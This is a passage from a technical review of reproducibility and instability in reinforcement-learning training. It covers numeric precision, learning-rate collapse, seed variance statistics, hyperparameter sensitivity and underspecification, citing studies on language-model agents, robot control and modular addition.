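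A low learning rate throughout would waste time early on, while training is still stable. Zhang and colleagues found a warning sign of instability in the length of the responses, which rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100. They prove that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the square of the length, so tripling the length raises this upper limit ninefold. Their schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. They recommend an interval of about 1.8 times the step at which the responses suddenly lengthen.

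The schedule stabilised training in both BF16 and FP16. For the smaller model, halving the learning rate every 125 or 204 steps prevented the collapse, but halving it every 250 steps only delayed it. The factor of 1.8 comes from two models, so it may not suit others.

The two studies also had conflicting results on which correction works. Capping the ratio for each token failed in the experiments by Qi and colleagues, but in those by Zhang and colleagues it was the only form of importance sampling that prevented a collapse. The studies used different models and problems. Qi and colleagues also made four updates per batch of attempts in their main test, while Zhang and colleagues made one.

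Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) found evidence for both explanations while preparing the study reported in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Qi and colleagues. Training in BF16 failed in both independent runs, despite a capped correction. Training in FP16 was stable, and the disagreement between the engines was much smaller.

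The number of updates per batch also mattered. In early tests on another model in BF16, Nohara and colleagues collected attempts on 512 problems per batch and made 16 updates, each using 32 problems. The disagreement between the engines grew, and scores on held-out problems fell. With 64 problems and one update per batch, the scores held steady. Because the number format was the same in both cases, the result fits Zhang and colleagues' view that the way the weights move affects the disagreement.

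Most plausibly, rounding creates the initial disagreement and training can then amplify it. FP16 reduces the initial disagreement, which prevents a collapse in some recipes but not all.

Chance also affects whether a run fails. One of the FP16 runs by Nohara and colleagues, which included a penalty for long answers, failed after the disagreement briefly jumped. A second run, started from scratch with the same configuration, finished normally. Comparing one run of each recipe can therefore mislead. If two recipes each collapse half the time, the first will collapse and the second will survive in a quarter of such comparisons. The FP16 collapse reported by Zhang and colleagues shows that FP16 does not always prevent the problem, but it provides little evidence of how often FP16 fails.

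### When rounding slows learning down

Precision also affects training through the weight updates. Near 0.01, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so an update of 0.00001 to a weight of that size is lost to rounding. A thousand such updates in the same direction should double the weight, but if the program rounds to BF16 after each one, the weight stays the same. Engineers normally prevent this by keeping a master copy of the weights in FP32, which is precise enough for small updates to add up.

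Some software for training robots omits the master copy. In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026) measured the effect of this omission in a 450-million-parameter model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Over three rounds of training, 96% of the weights in the part of the network that produces the movements did not change.

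Adding an FP32 master copy at the same learning rate made the results worse. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu trained the robot on seven tasks and counted a task as collapsed if its success rate fell below half its starting level. They tested two ways of adding random variation to the robot's movements:

| Variation in movements | Collapsed tasks without master copy | Collapsed tasks with master copy |
|---|---|---|
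| Fixed amount | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Amount adjusted to the situation | 0 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

With the master copy, the weights moved three to four times as far in the same number of rounds. Rounding had apparently been limiting their movement, and removing it made the learning rate too high in practice. Similarly, enlarging PPO's policy network in the Hopper experiments made each update change the policy much more. A lower learning rate might have made the master copy useful, but Yardımcı and Çoğurcu kept the rate fixed.

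Each cell of the table comes from only one run. With the fixed amount of variation and no master copy, two other seeds ended with one and zero collapsed tasks instead of four, so seeds alone can produce differences as large as those in the table. The master copy's effect on how far the weights move is better supported than its effect on the number of collapsed tasks.

### The learning rate of a web agent

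The learning rate had a larger effect in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, by Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to operate simple web pages by clicking, typing and choosing from menus. After learning from example solutions, the model could complete 27 of 55 tests (49.1%). They then applied GRPO in 18 runs, varying the learning rate, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the limit on each update, the starting model and the seed.

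None of the 18 runs was clearly better than the model before reinforcement learning. The learning rate had the largest effect, and that effect was harmful:

| Learning rate | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 49.1% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 52.7% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 49.1% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 33.3% (average of three seeds) |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% (both seeds) |

The apparent gain at the lowest rate was two extra successes in 55 tests. When Gan and colleagues repeated that recipe with six seeds, the average was 49.7%, almost the same as before training. At the two higher rates, the agent failed mostly because it wrote invalid commands, which made up 98% of the results at the highest rate.

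Training at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ impaired the agent, and doubling the rate to 2 × 10⁻⁵ made it useless. Four learning rates are too few to show whether performance drops abruptly at a critical value between those two or just declines steeply. The intermediate score at 1 × 10⁻⁵ suggests that at least part of the decline is gradual.

The range of harmful learning rates also depends on the rest of the training setup. At the highest rate, a modest penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented the collapse, and the agent passed and failed exactly the same tests as before training. Its weights still moved about twice as far as those of the collapsed agents, so how far the weights move is a poor guide to the damage. When the agent saw marked screenshots instead of the page's text, a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ did no clear harm, and the drop at 2 × 10⁻⁵, from 63.6% to 52.7%, could have been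 due to chance.

According to Gan and colleagues, GRPO could hardly have helped on these tasks. The agent samples its actions according to their probabilities during training, but always takes the most likely action in tests. The starting model succeeded in 49% of tests when it took the most likely action and in only 32% to 38% when it sampled, so the sampled attempts offered nothing better for it to learn from.

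The researchers tested this explanation on ten other tasks where sampling worked better than always taking the most likely action. The starting model scored 20% on them, and five of six GRPO runs raised that score by 12 to 22 points. Part of this gain may come from how they chose the tasks. A task was more likely to qualify if always taking the most likely action had scored low on it by bad luck, and such a score would tend to rise after almost any change to the policy.

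At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, which reliably damaged the agent on the first set of tasks, one seed fell to 14% on the second set and the other rose to 38%. Comparing sampled and most-likely actions before training takes little compute and, like the count of successful groups in the puzzle experiments, gives some indication of whether GRPO has anything to learn from.

### Turn limits and tool descriptions

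Changing what an agent is allowed to do or what it reads about its tools can also affect its score, even when its weights stay the same. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes several examples from a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching a collection of documents.

The agent did badly on questions that required several searches. When Verma raised the turn limit to four, accuracy on these questions rose by about 15 percentage points. If every search takes a turn and the final answer takes another, a question that needs three searches cannot be answered within three turns. Like the restriction on the poker player who could not call a bet, the old limit restricted what the agent could achieve, so the large effect of raising it is not evidence that the learning algorithm is fragile.

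Verma also rewrote the search tool description that the agent reads. Accuracy on held-out questions improved substantially, while the training score barely changed. But Verma tested both this change and the new turn limit by resuming training from a saved copy, so the weights changed too. With the new description, the agent trained for another 650 steps, which may explain some of the improvement.

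In a separate test, Verma gave the same trained agent several descriptions of the tool without further training. The best description raised accuracy by about one point on average, with larger changes on some sets of questions. The effect of wording alone was therefore much smaller than the gain from the turn limit.

Access to tools can matter more than their descriptions, especially when an agent has trained with them. In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 67 tools that help an agent develop machine-learning models, for example by checking a dataset for missing values. They gave the tools to six existing models without training the models to use them. Success on 25 tasks fell for four models and rose very slightly for the other two. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 65.2% to 61.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When Gemini also received written guidance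 on how to investigate each task, it reached 74.4%, though the guidance drew on known solutions.

Yu and colleagues then trained a 35-billion-parameter model to use the tools. The trained model succeeded in 69.2% of test runs with the tools and 51.2% without them, using the same weights. An 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way lost only about 3 points without the tools. A trained agent's score therefore applies to the agent together with its tools.

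### Training runs that agree

The same study shows that language-model agents do not always vary widely between runs. Yu and colleagues compared a reward that depends only on whether the agent completes the task with their own method, SPICE, which adds a reward for each use of a tool. The added reward is based on how much more likely that action becomes when the model can also see a summary of a correct solution. Both methods started with the same fine-tuned model and used the same data and tools.

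They repeated the training of the 35-billion-parameter model with three seeds. The averages were very close to the scores of the main runs:

| Reward and test | Main run | Average of three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| SPICE, familiar kinds of task | 69.2% | 68.7% |
| SPICE, new data sources or targets | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| Final result only, familiar kinds of task | 48.0% | 47.9% |
| Final result only, new data sources or targets | 44.0% | 43.0% |

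Every average is within one point of the main run's. Differences can cancel out in an average, but that is unlikely to have happened in all four comparisons. The 21-point gap between the two rewards on the familiar kinds of task is far larger than any difference the seeds seem to have produced. The gap on new data sources or targets is less certain because it is 5 points and comes from fewer tests.

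SPICE's success rate also changed little when Yu and colleagues varied the size of the additional reward. On the familiar kinds of task, it was 69.2% with the medium reward, 67.2% with a smaller one and 65.6% with a larger one. Assigning the rewards to the wrong actions, by shuffling them among actions of the same kind within a task, had a larger effect and lowered success to 59.2%. This was still 11 points higher than when only the final result was rewarded.

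The results were just as consistent without the additional rewards, so those rewards do not explain why the seeds agreed. A more likely reason is that all the runs started from the same model after the supervised stage. The comparison therefore leaves out any differences that arise in that stage, just as the shared checkpoints in the maze experiments removed most of the variation from early training.

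## Measuring how much results vary between runs and settings

Yu and colleagues' averages over three seeds closely matched their main runs, but averages can agree even when the individual runs behind them don't. Researchers can use repeated runs to measure how precisely they know a recipe's average score and how widely its individual runs differ. Adding runs makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't reduce the variation between runs.

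### An average that no run achieves

Suppose a recipe scores 0 out of 1,000 in 30% of its runs and 800 in the other 70%. The mean is 0.7 × 800 = 560. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 800 × √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 367. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the mean, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, or about 37 for 100 runs.

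| Interval | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ± standard error | 523 | 597 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 488 | 632 |
| Mean ± standard deviation | 193 | 927 |
| 5th to 95th percentile of the runs | 0 | 800 |

Only the last interval includes the failed runs. With 10,000 runs, the standard error would fall below 4, even though 30% of the runs would still fail. The standard deviation doesn't shrink like this as runs are added, but the interval based on it still excludes the failures and extends to 927, a score that no run achieves. In any example like this, the mean minus one standard deviation stays above zero as long as fewer than half of the runs fail.

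Learning curves can mislead in the same way. Researchers often plot the average score at each point in training, with a shaded band around it. In this example the curve would level off at 560, although every run ends at 0 or 800.

### One hundred runs on each of 59 tasks

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained agents on 59 simulated control tasks using PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. They ran each algorithm 100 times per task and scored each run by its average return over all of training.

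They then applied the Shapiro-Wilk test, which checks whether data depart from a normal distribution (a bell curve). Only about 32% of the results passed, whereas about 95% should have if every distribution had been normal. The other 68% were not all cases of all-or-nothing outcomes, because some had two peaks but others had a long tail on one side. PPO on the pendulum-swingup task clearly had two peaks, with 30% of runs failing with scores near zero. As in the example above, the mean minus the standard deviation was still higher than the scores of the failed runs.

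Tanaka and Mahmood propose a measure based on percentiles instead:

normalised range = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest score − lowest score) × 100%

The percentiles come from the runs of one recipe on one task. The highest and lowest scores are the task's limits or, if those are unknown, the most extreme results observed. In the example, the normalised range is (800 − 0)/1,000, or 80%.

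They used it to compare PPO and SAC with TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, two algorithms that learn a model of the environment and use it to plan ahead. The averages below cover 21 tasks:

| Algorithm | Training steps | Normalised range, whole run | Normalised range, last 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 29% | 33% |
| SAC | 1 million | 20% | 25% |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 12% | 11% |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 18% | 17% |

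The last column is a better measure of the trained agents, because an average over the whole run also depends on how quickly each agent learned. For PPO and SAC, the runs differed more at the end of training than in their averages over the whole run.

The researchers left out 27 other tasks because at least one algorithm did badly on them even in its best runs. An algorithm that fails every time has a normalised range near zero, so the measure is only useful alongside a typical score. It also misses rare failures. If 6% of the runs in the example failed, the range would still be 80%. If 4% failed, both percentiles would be 800 and the range would be zero, although the standard deviation would fall only from 190 to 157.

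Tanaka and Mahmood plot the learning curve of every run faintly and highlight those at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so each highlighted curve shows an agent's performance in an actual run.

### Tolerance intervals, profiles and trimmed means

With few runs, the 5th and 95th percentiles are little more than the worst and best results so far. Patterson and colleagues recommend describing the spread of individual agents with a tolerance interval, which accounts for the small number of runs. The researcher chooses a share of agents to cover, such as 90%, and a level of confidence, such as 95%. The calculation then widens the range between the observed percentiles, by more when there are fewer runs.

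A tolerance interval that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution needs more runs than most studies have. The range from the worst to the best of ten runs has only a 26% chance of covering at least 90% of the results a recipe could produce. Raising that chance to 95% takes 46 runs. Tanaka and Mahmood consider tolerance intervals harder to interpret than a simple percentile range. That is a fair objection with 100 runs, but with ten, the percentile range looks more certain than it is.

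A performance profile doesn't require choosing percentiles. For every possible score, it shows the share of runs that did better. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend it for comparing algorithms across many tasks. In the example, no run scored between 0 and 800, so the profile stays flat at 70% over that range and then drops to zero. A flat stretch is harder to interpret when the profile pools several tasks, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can also produce one. Plotting a separate profile for each task solves this, but comparing two algorithms on 59 tasks then means inspecting more than a hundred curves.

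Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. The usual summary, the median across games, needed 50 to 100 runs to become reliable. The interquartile mean gave much narrower confidence intervals from the same number of runs.

That stability comes from ignoring extreme results, which may be the ones that matter. With 30% of runs failing, the interquartile mean in the example is 720, while the ordinary mean is 560. With 20% failing, the interquartile mean is 800, the same as if no run had failed. Patterson and colleagues saw rare but severe failures of DQN in nearly every simple environment they tried, including a few agents that learned to jump off a cliff in every episode. They consider the interquartile mean most useful across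 collections of tasks, where a few trivial or impossible games would otherwise dominate the average.

### How few runs hide a failure

If a recipe fails in a fraction f of its runs, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − f)^n. With a failure rate of 30%, a researcher who does five runs has a 17% chance of seeing no failures.

| Failure rate | Chance that 5 runs show no failure | Chance that 10 runs show no failure | Runs needed to see one with 95% probability |
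|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | 9 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 299 |

For rare failures, the number in the last column is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. By the same arithmetic, ten runs without a failure are still compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 26%.

Patterson and colleagues encountered a 5% failure rate when they trained DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task. Their ten runs all went well, so the average looked too high and the spread too small. Several standard confidence intervals did not contain the true mean, which the researchers estimated from 250 runs. In their example, about 20 runs were enough to reveal the variation, but if 5% of runs fail, there is a 36% chance that 20 runs will include no failures.

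A few runs give only a rough estimate of how common a failure is. If three of ten runs fail, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate extends from 7% to 65%.

Enough runs to give a stable average can therefore be far too few to find failures. *CRAX* (2026), which presents a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety constraints, reports results from 20 seeds on eight tasks. On average, the confidence interval narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, and the paper concludes that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks. Five seeds may be enough to estimate the average, but if 10% of runs fail, a set of five would more often than not include no failures.

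### Telling two recipes apart

Comparing two averages takes more runs as the difference between them gets smaller. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the standard calculation gives

runs per recipe ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between runs / difference)²

Verma measured a standard deviation of about 0.05 between seeds when training language models. With that much variation, detecting a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds per recipe, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99, because the number of runs needed quadruples when the gain halves.

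The standard deviation in this formula must come from separate training runs. Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run, or the uncertainty from testing an agent on a limited number of questions. Neither measures how much results vary from one training run to another.

Testing only one trained agent can mislead, as the experiments in *Why2Speak* (2026) show. The paper trained models with one of two reward objectives and measured how strongly their behaviour depended on their reasoning. With the reward for accuracy, three seeds gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each effect was statistically significant compared with controls for the same trained model, but one was negative and two were positive, so the tests support conclusions about each model but very few about the training method. With the reward for faithful reasoning, all three effects were positive,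 from +0.063 to +0.110, but the difference between the two objectives was smaller than the variation between runs.

### Testing for two groups

When the results of a recipe seem to fall into two groups, researchers can test whether chance might have produced the gap. Hartigan's dip test compares the data with the closest distribution that has a single peak. Its p-value is the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the true distribution has only one peak. Another method fits a single bell curve and a mixture of two, then compares the fits, penalizing the mixture for its extra parameters.

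Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, used both methods on a 35-billion-parameter model that operates websites from screenshots. They trained the model to correct particular mistakes it made. On a copy of a job site, for example, it never clicked the filter for remote jobs because it wrongly treated the filter as already on. They scored each newly trained agent by the share of test screens where it made the right click.

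In an early version of their work, the researchers concluded that training could not fix this mistake, because it had produced no correct clicks in 14 tests. They withdrew the claim after repeating the training with five random seeds, which gave scores of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76.

Sahu and Pandey then examined ten runs. The dip test gave p = 0.07, compared with 0.38 for five runs. This does not reject unimodality at the usual threshold of 0.05, although they write that it "rejects unimodality", and a p-value of 0.07 from ten runs is weak evidence on its own. A mixture of two bell curves fitted clearly better than a single one, but this comparison can favour a mixture whenever the data are lopsided or pile up near a limit such as zero, even if there is only one peak. They also looked for two groups only on the hardest of their tasks, where they were most likely to find them.

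Three of the ten runs scored below 0.10, which suggests a failure rate of about 30%, while the fitted mixture puts 40% of runs in the lower group. With so few runs, the two estimates are compatible. In a larger set of 23 runs, seven failed badly, which is better evidence that severe failures are common but doesn't settle whether there is a real gap between the failures and the rest.

Tests of this kind are most useful when a plot of the individual results leaves some doubt. If 30 of 100 runs score near zero and the other 70 score near 800, the split is clear without a p-value.

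### Separating the sources of variation

Repeated runs can also show where the variation comes from, if researchers vary the possible sources separately. Sahu and Pandey collected three fresh batches of training data for each of three tasks and trained an agent on every batch with each of eight seeds. The data probably explain the difference if all eight agents from one batch do better than those from another, while a seed that does well on every batch is probably itself the cause. Any variation that neither explains is the remainder.

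Variances, the squares of standard deviations, add up when the sources are independent, so each source has a share of the total. For the click on the remote-jobs filter, the estimates were:

| Source | Standard deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of training data | 0.26 | 48% |
| Remainder | 0.22 | 34% |
| Seed | 0.12 | 10% |
| Differences between test screens | 0.10 | 7% |
| Repeating the same test | About 0 | About 0% |

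On the two easier tasks, the data explained only about 16% and 22%. Sahu and Pandey conclude that researchers should control the data first and the seed second.

The ranking in the table is less certain than it looks. Three batches are very few for estimating a standard deviation. Even with ideal data, the 95% confidence interval would run from about half the estimate to six times it. The 10% for the seed covers only seeds that help or hurt on every batch. A seed that helps with one batch and hurts with another adds to the remainder, as do small differences in how the hardware does the calculations. Agarwal and colleagues point out that fixing the seed does not always remove these hardware differences. Since the training data are part of the recipe, run-to-run variation includes both the seed and the remainder, which together have a standard deviation of about 0.25, almost the same as that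 for the data.

The way researchers create repeat runs can hide variation in the results. When Sahu and Pandey drew subsets from one batch instead of collecting new batches, the measured standard deviation on this task fell from 0.36 to 0.18. None of the 24 runs failed badly, compared with three of ten on fresh batches. If the true failure rate were 30%, a set of 24 runs would have no failures only about once in 5,000 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

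When results vary this much, comparing one run of each recipe is almost useless for telling which is better. With a standard deviation of 0.3 (30 percentage points), a recipe that is truly 7.7 points better would score lower about 43% of the time.

### A measure of hyperparameter sensitivity

Variation between settings is distinct from variation between runs. Omi and colleagues stress that running more seeds can't make up for trying too few configurations, because the extra seeds only provide information about the configurations already chosen.

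Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much an algorithm gains from tuning its settings separately for each environment. The calculation starts with many runs of every setting in every environment, scored by the average return during training. Because returns in one environment may be a thousand times larger than in another, the next step puts them on a common scale:

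normalised score = (average score − 5th percentile) / (95th percentile − 5th percentile)

Here the percentiles describe all results observed in that environment, across algorithms and settings. The tuned score is the average of the scores achieved with the best setting for each environment. The fixed score is the highest average that any single setting achieves across all environments. Sensitivity is the tuned score minus the fixed score.

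With two environments and three settings, the normalised scores might be:

| Setting | Environment A | Environment B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The tuned score is (1.0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95, the fixed score is 0.7, and the sensitivity is 0.25. If the researcher had not tried setting 3, the fixed score would be 0.6 and the sensitivity 0.35. The measured sensitivity depends on how finely the researcher samples the settings, as Adkins and colleagues acknowledge. A finer sweep can also raise the sensitivity by finding a setting that is excellent in only one environment.

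They applied the measure to PPO and six variants that rescale its inputs, advantages or value targets. They tried five values for each of four hyperparameters, 625 settings in all, and ran each setting 200 times in five simulated robot environments. No variant both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity. The three that rescale advantages all raised the tuned score but also made PPO more sensitive.

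In two of those three, sensitivity rose by more than the tuned score. Since the fixed score is the tuned score minus the sensitivity, these two variants must have done worse than plain PPO when both used one setting in every environment. They are improvements only for someone who can tune for each environment. By contrast, a variant of SAC in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) had a clearly higher tuned score than SAC at about the same sensitivity, so its fixed score must have been higher as well.

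Noise inflates measured sensitivity. Patterson and colleagues explain that the best of many noisy averages tends to be a lucky one, and the effect grows with the number of settings. Luck affects the tuned score more than the fixed score, because averaging the fixed score across environments cancels some of the luck. If all 625 settings were equally good in all five environments, the true sensitivity would be zero. With five runs per setting, however, the measured sensitivity would be about 0.77 times the standard deviation between runs, and with 200 runs it would still be about 0.12 times that standard deviation. Running the chosen settings again with new seeds removes the luck from their scores, though the first round may still have picked the wrong settings.

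Adkins and colleagues also removed any setting that diverged in more than 10% of its runs, and for the rest they averaged only the runs that did not diverge. A setting that diverged in 9% of its runs could therefore score as well as one that never diverged.

An algorithm can have low sensitivity even when good settings are hard to find. If one setting out of 625 is the best in every environment and the other 624 fail, the sensitivity is zero. The share of settings that score close to the best, which Töpperwien and colleagues used in the maze and cube experiments, would be low in this case, but it depends on what counts as close. For one of their algorithms on the medium-sized maze, 3% of settings came within 10% of the best score and 28% came within 20%.

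Adkins and colleagues also count how many hyperparameters need tuning, which neither of the previous measures does. They calculate the smallest number that must be tuned for each environment to keep 95% of the tuned score, with the rest left at their values in the best fixed setting.

All such results apply to a particular set of environments. When Adkins and colleagues left out each of their five environments in turn, the variants kept roughly the same positions relative to PPO. Rankings of algorithms can be less stable. Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets from their 57 robot and maze datasets. The algorithm that ranked first overall lost first place on both of their summary measures in about 25% of subsets of ten datasets and 15% of subsets of 20.

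### Locating a critical value

A sensitivity score summarizes performance across hundreds of settings in one number, so it can't show whether performance changes gradually or abruptly at a critical value. To find out, researchers vary one setting, keep the others fixed, and run the recipe many times at each value.

As with the language models of different sizes, a single run per value can easily create a false jump. Suppose the chance of success rises steadily over five values of a setting, from 0% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. With one run at each value, 75% of such experiments would show only failures up to some value and only successes above it. Their graphs would suggest a sharp threshold even though the true success rate rises steadily. With 20 runs at each value, the measured success rates would typically be within about 10 percentage points of the true ones, and the gradual rise would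 be visible.

A sensible search starts with widely spaced values, such as the powers of two that Patterson and colleagues suggest for step sizes. If the best result lies at one end of the range, the range is probably too narrow. If performance changes sharply between two neighbouring values, Patterson and colleagues advise testing more values in that region, because the sharpness may be an artefact of the spacing. Concentrating runs there also takes less compute than running every value many times. Running each of twenty values 59 times, which gives a good chance of seeing at least one failure at a value where 5% of runs fail, would take 1,180 runs.

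A coarse sweep can also miss a narrow range of settings. Step sizes are often spaced by factors of ten. If an algorithm works only within a range whose upper end is twice its lower end, such a sweep has about a 30% chance of including a step size that works. If the sweep misses that range, the algorithm seems to fail at every step size. A narrow band of failures between two good values is just as easy to miss, and more dangerous, because researchers who see good results on both sides have no reason to test between them.

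The individual results at each value of a setting are more informative than their average. If the runs fall into two groups whose scores stay about the same while the share of runs in each changes, the setting is changing the odds of success. If one group appears only on one side of some value, that value may be critical, as three layers was in the addition experiments. The number of runs always limits the evidence for such a threshold, though. Even if none of 20 runs succeeds at a value, the true success rate there could be as high as 14%.

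The length of training needed to tell a critical value from a steep slope grows as the search closes in. In the two-state problem, with its critical discount factor of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the number of updates before the estimate shrinks or grows tenfold is about

23 / |2g − 1|

At g = 0.51 this takes about 1,150 updates, at 0.501 about 11,500, and at 0.5001 about 115,000. Locating the critical value to one more decimal place therefore takes ten times as much training. A sweep with ever finer spacing but a fixed training length will eventually produce a smooth curve, even though the long-run outcome changes abruptly at 0.5.

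The value a sweep finds also depends on the settings that were held fixed. Changing one of them can shift that value, as in the fuller version of the same problem, so a researcher who does so has to repeat the sweep.

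## Agents with equal scores that behave differently elsewhere

Researchers who repeat a training run can see variation only in what they measure, usually the score on the training task. If ten runs all score 99%, the training recipe looks stable, but the ten agents may have earned that score in different ways and may therefore act differently in situations that training did not include.

### Many solutions to one training problem

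*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a standard model of an epidemic. Its two unknowns are the rate b at which an infected person passes on the disease and the number of days D for which that person stays infectious. At first, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate b − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference.

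Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.1 per day. The values b = 0.2 and D = 10 fit the data, and so do b = 0.6 and D = 2. In this model, the share of people infected at the peak is

1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = b × D

The first pair of values gives an R of 2 and a peak of 15% of the population, while the second gives an R of 1.2 and a peak of 1.5%. The two forecasts fit the past equally well, but their predicted peaks differ tenfold. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

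D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out examples of the kind used in training. The score therefore can't show which of these models a run produced. Researchers already knew that such ties were common, and D'Amour and colleagues added the argument that these ties are a major reason models fail in use.

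Misleading training data can also make models fail in use. If doctors have drawn ink marks around the cancers in the training photographs of skin, an accurate learner will rely on the ink, and every run will fail in much the same way on unmarked skin. In an underspecified problem, the data allow both good and bad solutions, and arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which one a run finds. Repeated runs then fail to different degrees, so researchers can tell the two causes apart by comparing runs.

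### Fifty image classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers with one recipe and different seeds. They tested them on ordinary photographs and on heavily altered copies of the same photographs:

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
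| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |

If the results follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 classifiers would be about half a point apart on ordinary photographs and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. With 50,000 test images, the random choice of images could explain a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points, so the classifiers did differ in how accurately they classified pixelated images. They hardly differed on images with changed brightness. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the altered ones.

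A larger classifier, first trained on many more images, was far more accurate on the altered photographs. Its accuracy still varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points when the contrast changed, even though the seeds affected only the final stage of training.

### Two methods of adding

The image experiment doesn't show how the 50 solutions worked. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) chose a task simple enough to study the solutions directly. They trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock (10 + 3 = 1), but with 59 numbers instead of 12.

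They described two methods, both of which place the numbers around a circle. In the Clock method, the network adds the angles of the two numbers. In the Pizza method, it finds the midpoint between them and uses the line through the centre and that midpoint. On a clock face, the midpoints for 10 + 3, 11 + 2 and 9 + 4 all lie on the line from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7, which corresponds to the answer 1. The Pizza method fails for opposite numbers such as 12 and 6, whose midpoint is the centre, so the networks combine several circles with the numbers in different orders.

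Adding angles requires multiplication. A network can multiply using attention, the component that controls how much each input affects the processing of the others. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between zero and its normal level. Networks with weak attention mostly used the Pizza method and those with strong attention mostly used the Clock method, with a sharp transition in between. In wider networks, the transition occurred at a higher attention strength. Different initial weights could also lead to different methods. All the networks in this comparison got every held-out sum right, so measuring their accuracy would not have revealed the transition.

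Later work disputes that these are two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both kinds of network carry out the same abstract procedure, despite low-level differences. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues compared hundreds of networks in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), and re-examined the two that Zhong and colleagues published as typical examples. In the layer after attention, where the methods should differ, both of those networks represented the pairs of numbers as the same flat disc, the pattern expected from the Pizza method. They conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training.

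This is good evidence that the networks don't divide cleanly into two algorithms, but the original two were not interchangeable. When Zhong and colleagues kept only the main parts of each network's number representation, the Clock network still got every sum right, while the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. Whether they count as two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how detailed the description is.

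The task also has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. Two networks that answer all of them correctly behave identically on the task, even if they use different internal methods. The difference in methods can affect behaviour only if someone alters the networks or gives them inputs that the test left out.

### How language models drift apart during training

No test can cover every possible input to a language model. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using five seeds for each size. They used KL divergence to measure how much the models' next-token probabilities differed at many points during training.

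For the first 16 steps, the models gave every token nearly the same probability, and the differences between seeds hardly changed. Between steps 16 and 256, the models became much more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, while they learned to use the surrounding text. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again. The smallest models did not, and finished training about as far apart as they had started.

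The models' predictions of real text improved throughout, even while models trained from different seeds were becoming less alike. A researcher who tracked only prediction error would have seen steady progress and no sign of this divergence.

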